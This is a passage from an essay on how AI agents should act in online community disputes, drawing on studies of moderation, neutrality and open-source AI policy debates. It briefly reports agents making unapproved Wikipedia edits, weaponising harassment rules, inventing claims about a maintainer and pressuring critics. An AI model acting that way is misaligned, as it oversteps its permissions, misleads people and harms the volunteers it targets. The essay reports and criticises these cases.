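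It is hard to know who is in the wrong. In Reddit cases where human moderators had disagreed, the best language model that Alipour and colleagues tested did barely better than chance. People also use accusations of harassment as weapons. Tom cited Wikipedia's harassment rule against an editor who was trying to stop Tom's unapproved edits. But some cases are easy. If somebody has posted Petra's address, the agent can see that the post breaks a rule without deciding whether she should stay.

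It is less clear that the agent should confront the offender in public. In 2019 and 2020, Hemphill and colleagues ran bots on Reddit that answered insults with messages the researchers had written, some sympathetic and some scolding. The 2,955 users assigned to get a reply were about as likely to insult someone in the next week as users who got none. Among the most frequent insulters, the replies did seem to reduce the number of insults, but not the share of their comments that were insults. The researchers had also posted ordinary comments from the bots' accounts to make them look human, so an openly artificial agent might do better or worse.

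In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a chatbot's replies to hateful posts to 52 people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Participants rated the bot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility and 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Some found it reassuring that something had answered, and some felt less need to speak up themselves. One participant said the bot's reply to a fairly mild opinion felt like an attack. Because the participants already opposed hate speech, a divided forum would probably be harder to convince.

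Neither experiment tested reports to moderators, but there are good reasons to expect them to work better than a bot's comments in the thread. Moderators can remove a post or suspend its author, and a conduct committee can issue a formal warning, as CNCF's did, while a bot in the thread can only add another comment. Reporting also requires less judgment from the agent, because it can identify the post and the rule and let people decide. A mistaken report wastes a few minutes of a moderator's time but doesn't shame anyone in public.

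An agent can also help Petra directly. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a system that drafts replies to abusive messages and lets the victim decide whether to use them. Evaluators found the drafts more helpful than the victims' own replies. Petra may prefer to say nothing, and an agent that defends her in public without asking takes that choice away.

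### Evidence that settles a point

An agent can read ten years of a project's mailing list in minutes. If a maintainer claims that the community voted for a rule in 2019 and the archive has no record of a vote, an agent that keeps quiet may let a false claim decide the dispute. Wang and colleagues trace the case for speaking up to a liberal tradition of answering falsehood with exposure and debate rather than suppression. Participants in their study thought more highly of replies that gave facts or corrected errors than of replies that condemned the speaker or expressed support for the target.

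This argument is narrower than it seems. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes between AI as a tool that helps people reason and AI as a participant whose contributions carry their own weight. It reviews 1,980 discussions on citizens' assembly topics, each among five agents. One measure compares how closely each pair of participants agrees about the relevant considerations with how closely they agree about what to do. A group scores well when these levels of agreement match, even if both are low. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but they produced only small gains on this measure, mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies.

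Fulay and colleagues' experiment with delegates and trustees is consistent with this. On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to cut carbon emissions, the models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. But their default positions already matched the experts on all of those questions. The models were probably drifting towards their defaults both on these questions and on those with no correct answer. That drift helps when the default is correct, but it distorts the result when there is no correct answer.

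So an agent has a good case for correcting the claim about the 2019 vote, and a much weaker one for telling the project what rule it should have. It should link to the archive so that readers can check the correction themselves, because agents make things up, as Shambaugh says the matplotlib agent did about him. An agent can also mislead with true statements if it corrects only one camp's errors. It can avoid this by checking both camps' claims, or by saying who asked for the check and what it covered.

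A correction may also fail to settle the dispute. The matplotlib agent's benchmark, for example, had no bearing on who the task was for. An agent that makes its point and still loses should consider that the decision may never have depended on that point.

### Judging a contribution on its merits

Both agents complained in 2026 that people had judged them for what they were instead of what they had done. The principle behind this complaint is respectable. Jürgen Habermas, whom Anthis and colleagues quote, wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail in public debate. Wikipedia's consensus rule rests on the same idea. If a proposed ban would break the forum's own rules, that is true even when an agent is the one who notices.

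Agents can gain influence in ways that have little to do with merit. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents representing invented people tried to agree on a budget. Agents had more influence on the result when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 ahead of the four others. Using structured logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference, though a logical style doesn't guarantee a sound argument. Another AI wrote the final budget, so people might respond differently. Human debates also reward confidence and stamina, but an operator can give an agent unlimited stamina with one line of instructions.

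The merit argument also doesn't settle who gets a vote or how much volunteers have to read. A community can use an agent's argument without treating the agent as a member. Anyone with standing who finds the argument convincing can repeat it in their own name and answer questions about it. If nobody with standing will do that, the argument has probably failed on its merits, at least for now. Posting it repeatedly or investigating the people who rejected it adds pressure but doesn't improve the argument.

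### When there is no proper channel

Campaigning is easiest to defend when the person running a project is mistreating someone. Many projects have no written procedure for such a complaint, so people sometimes go public, and they are sometimes right to do so.

An agent that finds evidence of such mistreatment can give it to the victim, help them write a public post, or report it to the foundation or website that hosts the project. A person then decides whether to publish, and can answer questions and withdraw the accusation if it proves false. This will sometimes fail, because victims may be too frightened to speak and hosts may not care. In those cases, the agent's restraint may allow the mistreatment to continue. But an agent that had mistaken the bully for the victim would campaign just as hard as one that was right, and the person it accused might be unable to find out who was responsible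 for the agent.

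## The case for neutrality

A neutral agent can be useful without knowing who deserves to win, while an agent that campaigns has to be right about it. If both camps trust the neutral agent's account of a dispute, they can at least argue about the same rule and the same record, and the losers have less reason to think somebody rigged the process. Stray and colleagues take a similar view of AI that answers political questions. Following research on mediation, they hold that the point of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, and they define neutrality so that researchers can test it by asking people what they think of an answer.

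### Balanced approval

Suppose that two groups disagree and that an AI could give many different answers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that each group gives to an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. First, discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one group more and the other group no less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

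y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all answers y on the frontier

Stray and colleagues call this "maximum equal approval". For example, suppose that Petra's critics and friends on the synthesizer forum rate five replies that the forum's agent could post about the proposed ban. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Critics | Friends | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
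| Argues against the ban | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Gives both cases but dwells on her insults | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Gives both cases at equal length | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Remarks only that opinions differ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The last reply has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the reply that gives both cases at equal length. The other four replies are on the frontier because moving from any of them to another pleases one group less. Of these four, the equal-length reply has the smallest gap, so it counts as neutral. Under this definition, an agent is not neutral merely because it is equally useless to everyone.

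The researchers tested this on 20 American political issues, such as abortion, gun control and student debt, where people disagree about values and not just facts. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. They collected eight answers to each question. Five were ordinary answers from five different models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: a case for the policy, a case against it, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

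The raters were 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site, with quotas of 45 percent conservatives, 40 percent liberals and 15 percent moderates. Each person stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue because many held a mix of liberal and conservative views. The sample was mostly female and fairly young, and the researchers raised the pay for conservatives because they were hard to find.

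The balanced answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and less than 0.5 with the other. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type was on more than three. Liberals approved of the ordinary answers from four of the five models more than conservatives did. On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. But it was 26 percent lower among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent lower among liberals on cutting police budgets. The researchers attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side's case. An agent that gives a balanced answer in a bitter dispute should expect similar drops in approval.

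These raters were judging about 150 words on national politics and had no stake in the result. An agent also can't survey a forum's members before every post. But it can write each side's case separately and then combine them at equal length, as GPT-5.4 did, and ask someone from each side to correct their side's paragraph before it posts the summary.

The study also assumed that each issue has two sides and that everyone can tell what they are. In Petra's case, some members might want a month's suspension, and others might object to moderators deciding the matter at all. Stray and colleagues suggest that if there are n people and room for k positions, any group of at least n/k people who broadly agree should have its position included. On a forum of 90 members with room for three positions, a group would need at least 30 people.

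Weighting views by how many people hold them suits opinion surveys better than volunteer communities. It rewards anyone who uses sock puppets, and under rough or lazy consensus, an objection counts even if only one person raises it. An agent should include every objection that the community's own rules require people to answer, however few members share it.

### What a neutral agent does

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) distinguishes mediation from moderation. Moderators remove posts or people, which can restore order without resolving the disagreement, while mediators help the parties reach a voluntary agreement. Mediation takes a lot of time and effort, so the researchers ask whether AI could do some of the work.

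They argue that earlier systems relied too much on the text of the discussion. A mediator needs to know what the dispute is about, the community's culture (its goals, norms and expectations), and the roles and relationships of the people involved. One of the researchers recalls running a meeting in which designers and developers argued. The researcher understood both jobs but hesitated to step in, not knowing whose views usually had the most influence or how the company had settled such disputes before.

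In a framework that researchers have proposed, the mediator alternates between two cycles. It gathers and processes information to explain where the discussion stands, then gathers and processes more to help the discussion move forward. The researchers have so far tested only the framework's early steps, on Wikipedia.

On Petra's forum, explaining where things stand means summarising the positions and supplying the relevant rule and precedents. The agent can find the rule on bans in seconds, but precedents are harder because a selective list could support either camp. The agent should list every comparable case or explain how it chose the ones it lists. It also needs some knowledge of the community's culture, since a rule that nobody has enforced for years may not be much of a guide. Many projects have no governance file, so old cases may be all the agent has to work from.

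An agent can help the discussion forward by finding common ground and drafting options. Cho and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine, which collects people's opinions on a political topic and redrafts a statement until the group can agree on it. Petra's critics and friends might both accept that newcomers deserve civil replies and that somebody has to answer the difficult questions. Agreeing on this wouldn't settle whether to ban her, but it would give them a shared problem to work on.

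The agent could then draft a list of options, such as a ban, a month's suspension, a final warning, or a rule that Petra may answer only questions marked as advanced. Whoever writes the list has some power over the result, because members may never consider an option that isn't on it. The agent should therefore include doing nothing as an option, let anyone add to the list, and not recommend any option.

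An agent can also help quieter members be heard. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that runs spoken discussions among groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. The platform manages speaking turns, privately encourages quiet participants to speak, and can suggest the arguments that the group has discussed least. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to this platform, a video call with a human moderator, or an in-person meeting with a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

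That is good evidence that software can run an orderly discussion among strangers, but weaker evidence that it can settle a feud, because participants in such discussions don't have to agree on anything or decide whether one of them has to leave.

### Advising people who judge unequal parties

A neutral agent will often be helping a moderator decide between a strong party and a weak one. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu et al., 2026) studied how AI advice affects such decisions. The study used 100 real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, and altered versions of each. Most altered versions added one cue to one party's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation or technical language.

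Fifty participants judged 70 cases each, using a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw advice that they believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had written using the verdicts and reasons given by the site's volunteer reviewers. This let the researchers study how people respond to AI advice without the results depending on the quality of a particular model.

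When people had no advice, five cues moved them towards the business: citing rules, making threats, offering compensation, using expert language and writing more. Several of these cues helped the business even when they appeared in the customer's statement. One participant thought that a threat from a business seemed official, while a customer's threat just expressed emotion.

The advice weakened the effects of threats, compensation, expert language and length, and the effect of expert language was no longer statistically significant. In cases with a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among participants who received advice than among those who didn't. But the advice made citing rules more effective, raising support for the business by 8.3 points. It also introduced a bias in favour of statements that cited an outside source. The citations were empty links,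 but one participant trusted them more because they assumed the AI had checked them.

These results come from one kind of dispute in one country, and the advice named a party to support, so it wasn't neutral. The researchers also tested ten cues in each group, which makes the weaker results less certain. The evidence is fairly strong that threats and compensation swayed people who got no advice, and that citing rules swayed people who did.

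The result on rules is a problem for neutral agents, because supplying the relevant rule is one of their main jobs. Long-standing members usually know the rules best and cite them most, and an agent that repeats a citation may make it look verified. When an agent quotes a rule, it should also say whether anyone disputes that the rule applies. It should open every link it passes on, or say that it hasn't.

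### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

How neutral an agent is by default depends partly on the company that trained its model. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's main reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern applies even to small forums, because the same model may be running agents on hundreds of them.

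Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be evasive either. The text condemns "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and allows Claude to say that some things are false. It also prohibits creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. On Petra's forum, a Claude agent could decline to give an opinion on the ban. But if a critic misstated her record of warnings, the agent shouldn't reply that accounts differ.

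Operators can turn off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives. Anthropic's example is a service that provides one-sided material for debate practice, where everyone knows the material is one-sided. Forum members would not know that an agent favored one side unless somebody told them, and Anthropic wants Claude to basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. An operator could therefore probably have a Claude agent argue openly for one camp, but not while posing as a neutral helper.

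Anthropic warns on the constitution's web page that Claude may not always behave as the text describes. Tom, the agent blocked on Wikipedia, ran on Claude. Its one-sided blog post looks very much like selective emphasis, though Tom's operator may have requested it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists its rules, including "Assume an objective point of view", a default that users could change. Another rule barred the model from helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

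OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. An agent that comes across a dispute while updating a project's documentation is in such a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. In a governance dispute, these values point towards obeying the community's rules on agents and helping members to decide.

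Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so the default of objectivity has probably survived in some form. Governance disputes are often difficult, but Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### False balance

A balanced summary can make a baseless claim look as respectable as a well-supported one. Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, asking whether people favoured a carbon tax, for example, rather than whether the climate was changing. Balanced answers received very low ratings 4 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for one-sided answers. But people who disliked a balanced answer were more likely to complain that it presented two sides where there was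 only one. One opponent of school vouchers insisted that supporters were simply wrong.

School vouchers are a policy question that many people disagree about, so that rater was probably asking for agreement more than accuracy. The general worry is still sound, because both camps can approve of a false statement. The researchers expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make neutral answers more truthful, but they haven't tested this.

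An agent can separate questions of fact from the choice the community has to make, and balance competing views only on the choice. In a dispute over a rule, for example, it can say whether the project ever voted for the rule, even if the answer embarrasses one camp, and leave the members to decide whether the rule is a good one.

### Loaded summaries

An agent can give both camps equal space and still favour one of them. It might call one member's replies "scathing" or "blunt", and the choice affects which side looks more reasonable. What it leaves out can matter even more. Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors, who each read a real discussion, wrote their own summary and then reviewed one by an AI. The editors identified 13 elements they needed to understand a dispute, including usernames, judgments about sources, editors' behaviour and breaches of the rules. They found that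 the AI summaries often missed elements specific to the community. If one account made five of the eight objections to a proposal, for example, a summary without usernames would hide that most of the objections came from one person.

Li and colleagues also found that advice explaining what was wrong with one party's position significantly shifted people's judgments, towards the customer. Advice that gave only reasons in favour of a party had no significant effect, and neither did advice that mixed the two. One critical sentence about Petra might therefore sway readers more than a paragraph of praise, even in a summary that gives each camp the same number of words.

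Quoting people directly and linking to their posts reduces the risk of an unfair summary, though the agent still has to choose the quotations. Letting each camp correct the description of its own position helps more. Complaints will continue, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect). A complaint is therefore weak evidence that a summary is unfair, but complaints from both camps don't prove that it is fair, since it may misrepresent both. The agent should ask those who complain what is missing, check their answers, and make any corrections publicly.

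### Neutrality and power

If one party already holds power, treating both alike may let that party keep it. Stray and colleagues discuss this objection, citing the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, and give three replies.

Balanced approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and minorities usually have less power. In an online community, though, the small group is often the one in charge. If three maintainers are in a dispute with two hundred users, giving both groups equal weight helps the maintainers, who already decide which code to accept.

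Supporters of neutrality also argue that people often disagree about which side has more power. That is true in national politics, but on a forum everyone can see who can ban whom. Informal influence is harder to judge, and a popular member without a title may have more of it than a new moderator.

The best reply from advocates of neutrality is that an agent that favours either side, even the weaker one, drives the other away from a source that both might have trusted. In a volunteer community, moderators can also remove an agent they believe is working against them.

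The objection is strongest when the people in power also control the agent. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draft rules with Meta's chatbot and comment on mock-ups of other AI features. Those who ran large, formal groups found the help useful and thought it strengthened their authority, while those who ran small groups of friends or relatives mostly considered it unnecessary or even harmful to relationships. Many administrators objected to AI that makes rules using only the administrator's input, even though it would have given them more control. An agent that learns about a dispute only from the moderators is likely to describe it as they see it, so agents should take information from ordinary members on the same terms.

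An agent can also be neutral about the result while making sure that the weaker party can use the process. It can tell Petra how to appeal, and tell everyone who will decide and whether that person is involved in the dispute. It should also point out what happens if nobody agrees, because if the moderators have already suspended her, every week of delay benefits her critics. None of this is partisan if the agent would do the same for a critic.

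Neutrality works less well when the complaint is about the moderators who run the agent. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that mediators with close ties to a conflict do sometimes succeed, so an agent that is open about who operates it could still succeed. But the moderators can change its instructions or switch it off at any time, and a member who has just accused them of abusing their power has little reason to trust it, however fair its summaries are.

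## The case for stepping back

An agent that cannot win both camps' trust can still stop posting. Supporters of stepping back think it should usually have stayed out of the dispute from the start, even if its summaries were fair. Their reasons concern the agent's place in the community more than the quality of its contributions.

### Standing and accountability

Members have to live with a community's decisions. If the synthesizer forum bans Petra, her friends lose her company and newcomers lose her answers, while the forum's agent carries on as before. According to this argument, people get a say because decisions affect them, so an agent has no claim to one.

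Other people may also gain influence through an agent. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that if agents gather enough votes in a DAO, the results may reflect the preferences of a few model operators rather than those of the wider community. It proposes capping the share of votes that AI can hold. A cap could work where a community counts votes, but it is hard to apply on a mailing list, where a single objection can hold up a decision.

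The argument from standing applies to agents that speak for themselves. An agent that passes on Yusuf's view relies on his standing, and he will live with the result. The argument also depends on whether agents have interests of their own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind similar to an adult human's, who has no say over the rules she lives under, and argues that this plausibly wrongs her. If agents had interests like Emma's, standing would become a reason to include them, but nobody has shown that the agents now posting in forums do.

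Accountability is a separate problem. CNCF could require a maintainer to take a communication course because the maintainer had a position to lose. An agent loses nothing when a community blocks it, and its operator can open another account. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. Most would not reject a change only because AI wrote it, but many wanted a person who understood the change, could explain it and would maintain it. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

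This objection is much weaker if a named operator follows the discussion and takes responsibility for the agent. But an operator who does that could often write the comment themselves.

### The cost of reading

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes a "generation-verification asymmetry", in which the effort needed to produce contributions falls faster than the effort needed to check them. Maintainers of one project, quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), did not want code review to become "babysitting someone's Claude instance". In *"Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, on the developers' list for the mapping program QGIS, Troxel (2026) recalled taking the time to comment on a patch in another project and getting vacuous, machine-written replies. Troxel wanted QGIS to bar generated code and discussion from all its forums.

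*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 projects. In 2025, the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18.18 percent lower than earlier trends predicted. Other things changed that year too, so AI may not explain the whole drop. One mentor told colleagues that beginners' mistakes had been enjoyable to review because they showed a genuine effort to learn, but that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Rahman and colleagues found a similar change. Of the 195 reviewers who gave a substantive account of how AI had affected their communication, 54 described less mentoring and a blunter, more transactional tone.

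These studies are about code, and arguments may take even more work to check because nobody can run a test suite on them. Under rough consensus, an agent can write ten objections in a minute that take volunteers an evening to work through.

Some open-source developers argue that automated messages have always been spam, so a ban on agents' comments just applies an existing rule to new software. Under that rule, a project's owners can set up a bot to review code, but nobody else can send one uninvited. A person may write with AI's help as long as that person presses "send" and takes responsibility for the words.

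This argument is appealing because a moderator can apply it without having any opinion about AI. It also fits Wikipedia's practice of requiring approval for bots. But people object to spam mainly because it is unwanted and usually worthless, and a single comment linking to a missing vote record is neither to the person who needed it. The argument is therefore a better reason to require agents to get permission than to consider their comments worthless.

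### Judging one's own case

Under an old legal principle, nobody should be a judge in their own case. If a community debating whether to allow AI decides on a ban, the agent's work there ends and its operator loses whatever that work was meant to achieve. The operator therefore has a clear interest in the outcome, though it is harder to establish whether the model itself is biased towards AI.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models mostly chose the one written by a model. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from a later version of the study. Each of five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. But the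 models showed no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. An agent summarising a debate might therefore give too much weight to comments written with AI, although findings about product descriptions may not apply to arguments about policy.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested models' attitudes to AI as a field. When 11 models estimated salaries, changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised their estimates by about 10 percent. The real difference between the matched jobs was under 3 percent.

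Other evidence suggests that models can be biased against AI. In one test in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose AI-written literary passages over human ones 49.7 percent of the time without labels, but only 39.6 percent of the time when the passages were correctly labelled. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) also found no uniform preference for either group. Nobody can safely assume that an agent will or won't favour AI.

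A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases without waiting for proof of bias, and an agent that summarises or moderates a debate about AI should do the same. The comparison is weaker for an agent that only takes part in the debate, because human members argue for their own interests all the time and nobody asks them to leave. If such an agent should also stay out, it is because it lacks standing in the community.

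### How neutral wording failed at GHC

In July 2026, the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, spent weeks arguing about AI on their mailing list. The dispute had begun with a ticket titled "Ban all LLM [large language model] contributions". On 10 July, Peyton Jones (2026), one of the compiler's original authors, posted a draft policy and warned that no policy would please everyone.

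The draft allowed AI tools but included the sentence "We strongly prefer human-written code". Moritz Angermann, a contributor who uses such tools, took this to mean that he should stay away. Peyton Jones replied that he had meant something else and asked for better wording. Angermann said he would rather have a ban than a policy that ranked contributors by their tools, although a ban would drive him out. Josh Meredith (2026) answered that the policy judged software, not the people who used it. Julian Ospald, one of AI's strongest critics on the list, also thought the draft was biased and said he would now support only a ban. Angermann and Ospald, the two main opponents, both considered a ban more honest than the compromise.

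Peyton Jones then removed the statement of preference. In his message of 21 July, he described the aim as "neither pro nor anti" and hoped that the text would be "equally un-satisfying to everyone". He also acknowledged that people might disagree about what neutrality meant. Wolfgang Jeltsch thought the draft had moved towards the "pro-LLM" side. A developer who signed as Tom withdrew support because the deleted preference had been the heart of the document.

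Tom (2026) later suggested "A large portion of the community prefers human-written code". In a reply quoted by Jaro Reinders (2026), Angermann said he could live with "some contributors", but that "a large portion" would require a representative consultation and agreement on who belonged to the community. By 26 July, Jeltsch (2026) thought the revisions had weakened the policy too much for it to serve as a compromise.

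An agent trying to mediate would have had to choose between "we", "some contributors" and "a large portion". Each implies an answer to the disputed question of what the community wanted. The humans couldn't find neutral wording either, so the episode doesn't show that an agent would have done worse. But an agent would have been proposing rules about AI to people who already distrusted AI-written text.

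Tom complained about a 792-word email that disclosed an LLM's help only at the end, and worried that supporters of AI would "drown out the other voices by word count". Tom also explained that such text is tiring because readers puzzle over its strange sentences. That effort may be worthwhile when a person wrote the text, since the writer or the reader may have misunderstood something, but it is wasted if a machine produced it and nobody meant it.

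Ospald and Angermann made more progress in private. They talked by video for two days and then published *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* on 28 July. In it, they ask contributors to label generated content and call it inappropriate to feed someone's email into an LLM to generate an answer. Teo Camarasu, another developer, liked it as a statement but found it far too weak as a policy. In early August, list members were still discussing what to adopt.

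People on both sides agreed much more about agents than about AI-assisted code. Peyton Jones wanted a human to vouch for every line, and Angermann (2026) said he would not tolerate having to talk to somebody's chatbot. The debate is therefore stronger support for keeping agents out of the conversation than for any particular rule about how people write code.

### Four ways to step back

An agent can stay out of a dispute entirely. For example, an agent updating a project's documentation can leave the disputed list of leaders alone and tell its operator why. This gives the people in the dispute nothing extra to read. Staying out should be the default for an agent that nobody in the community invited.

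Leaving on request means stopping when somebody asks, without arguing. An uninvited agent should leave no matter who asks. An agent that the community deployed needs a stricter rule, because otherwise one of Petra's critics could remove it as soon as it posted her real record. When asked to leave, it should stop posting in the thread and ask an uninvolved moderator to decide whether it should return.

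An agent can also stop enforcing a rule while members dispute it. If the forum's agent hides posts that break a rule on sarcasm, for example, it can leave those posts up until members decide, and continue to remove spam. It should announce the pause, since people who rely on the rule will otherwise think it is still in force. The pause also gives the rule's opponents what they want for the time being. If the moderators would rather keep the rule in force, a human can enforce it.

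Handing over to the operator makes sense when somebody has questions about the agent's conduct. The operator has to be willing to take over, which Rathbun's operator was not. If the operator is a party to the dispute, the agent should instead hand any moderating work to an uninvolved moderator and leave the operator to argue their own case.

A good exit message is short. On Petra's forum, the agent could write: "I am an agent run by Ines, and I won't post in this thread again. I hid two replies on Tuesday, linked here, and a moderator can restore them. Please send any questions to Ines." Members then know what the agent did, how to undo it and whom to ask. The message leaves out opinions on the ban, complaints about how people treated the agent, final arguments and conditions for staying away.

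People often leave less gracefully. On 14 July, Jeltsch ended an exchange with Angermann by accusing him of subtle misrepresentations and of stifling discussion, and declined to answer his arguments in detail. Angermann replied sarcastically that perhaps he should have used tools to write a coherent response in English. Members of a community can recover from such exchanges. Ospald announced his "last reply" on 17 July, with a long statement of his views, and was working with Angermann less than two weeks later. An agent has no such relationship to repair, and if it left with an accusation, people would be arguing with an account that had said it would not answer.

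### What stepping back can cost

If an agent stays silent, someone may be harmed. If a member posts Petra's address, the agent should still report it before it withdraws. But a report does little good if the moderators are the ones mistreating her, and then withdrawing leaves her worse off.

Ospald's broader objection was that not taking a stand on AI meant silently agreeing to a "global experiment". This is a fair challenge to a member whose vote could change the policy, but it has less force against an agent with no vote, unless the agent is withholding facts that the members need.

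An agent that moderates a forum also shouldn't stop working entirely in the middle of a dispute, because spam would get through, reports would go unanswered, and whichever camp posts more aggressively might benefit. It should keep doing the routine work that nobody disputes and pass contested cases to a named human, with the relevant records. The forum's owners should choose that human before a dispute starts, because the agent may not find a volunteer once people are angry. If no human is available, the agent should prefer reversible actions, such as holding a post for review instead of deleting it.

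The objection that troubled GHC's developers most was that rules against AI can exclude people. Angermann, who works in three or four languages, defended using LLMs to improve one's English. Tom Ellis (2026) wrote that contributing to GHC had seemed possible only since LLMs arrived, because he lacked the stamina to do it without them. Some projects' rules would affect both of them. In a forum thread begun by Poddoku, *Beyond "Loop Engineering"*, one developer described a project that bans LLMs from all communication between people, including the messages that accompany code changes.

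Asking agents to step back needn't go that far. Angermann disclosed that he had used AI to rephrase parts of one email, but he had reviewed every suggestion and he answered the replies himself. It is harder to distinguish this kind of help from an agent's participation when someone approves an agent's drafts without reading them closely, because moderators see the same text either way. A community could ask whether the person can discuss the message in their own words, in any language, and should give them the benefit of the doubt. Treating every polished comment as an agent's would punish the people who most need the help. Closing a project to outsiders does similar harm, as Afroz and colleagues point out, because projects draw their future maintainers from newcomers.

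### Three questions that divide the views

**Can models be neutral?** People who think a careful agent can describe both camps fairly will see its withdrawal as a waste. But many at GHC thought that every choice of words favours a camp, and anyone who agrees with them will see the agent's summary as another partisan post. Whether an agent can be neutral may also depend on whether the dispute is about bans or about AI.

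A single comment from an agent takes a minute to read and may be useful. Supporters of stepping back worry about hundreds of agents commenting, many of them running on the same few models, and about the volunteers who have to read every comment. An agent deciding whether to post sees only its own comment, so it may underestimate how many there will be.

Communities differ in how much AI involvement they have consented to. In August 2026, Debian voted neither to endorse nor to prohibit generative AI and made contributors responsible for what they submit, according to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*. GCC had decided in July to refuse legally significant contributions containing LLM output, as It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* reports. But permission to submit AI-assisted code doesn't allow an agent to join an argument about who runs the project. If a community does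 invite an agent into such an argument, the objection about spam no longer applies, because members have agreed to spend time reading its posts. The agent would still have a conflict of interest if the argument turned to AI.

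## Which stances language models take, and how firmly

Experiments can settle part of the argument over whether models can be neutral. A model's stance is the position its output favours on a contested question, whether or not anyone asked for its opinion. Most tests of stance are about national politics and wars rather than maintainers and moderators, so applying their results to a governance dispute takes some care.

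### How researchers measure a stance

The simplest way to find a model's stance is to ask it a question with two possible answers many times and count the answers. Researchers also paraphrase or reverse the question, because models are sensitive to wording. If a model answers yes to both "Was the ban fair?" and "Was the ban unfair?", it tends to agree with whatever it is asked and has no stance on the ban.

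To see how firm a stance is, researchers add arguments for the other side to the prompt and ask again. Some newer tests have the model react to something a real person wrote, which is closer to what agents do online but requires a way to decide which side each reaction favours. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to decide. When people checked a sample of 35 cases, the second model was right about 31 of the replies to a post and 28 of the comments that quoted a post.

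An agent in a dispute may face any of these situations. If it votes in a poll, it has to choose between fixed answers. If it comments late in a thread, it has read the earlier arguments. If somebody tags it under a single post, it may see little besides that post.

### Which sides models favour

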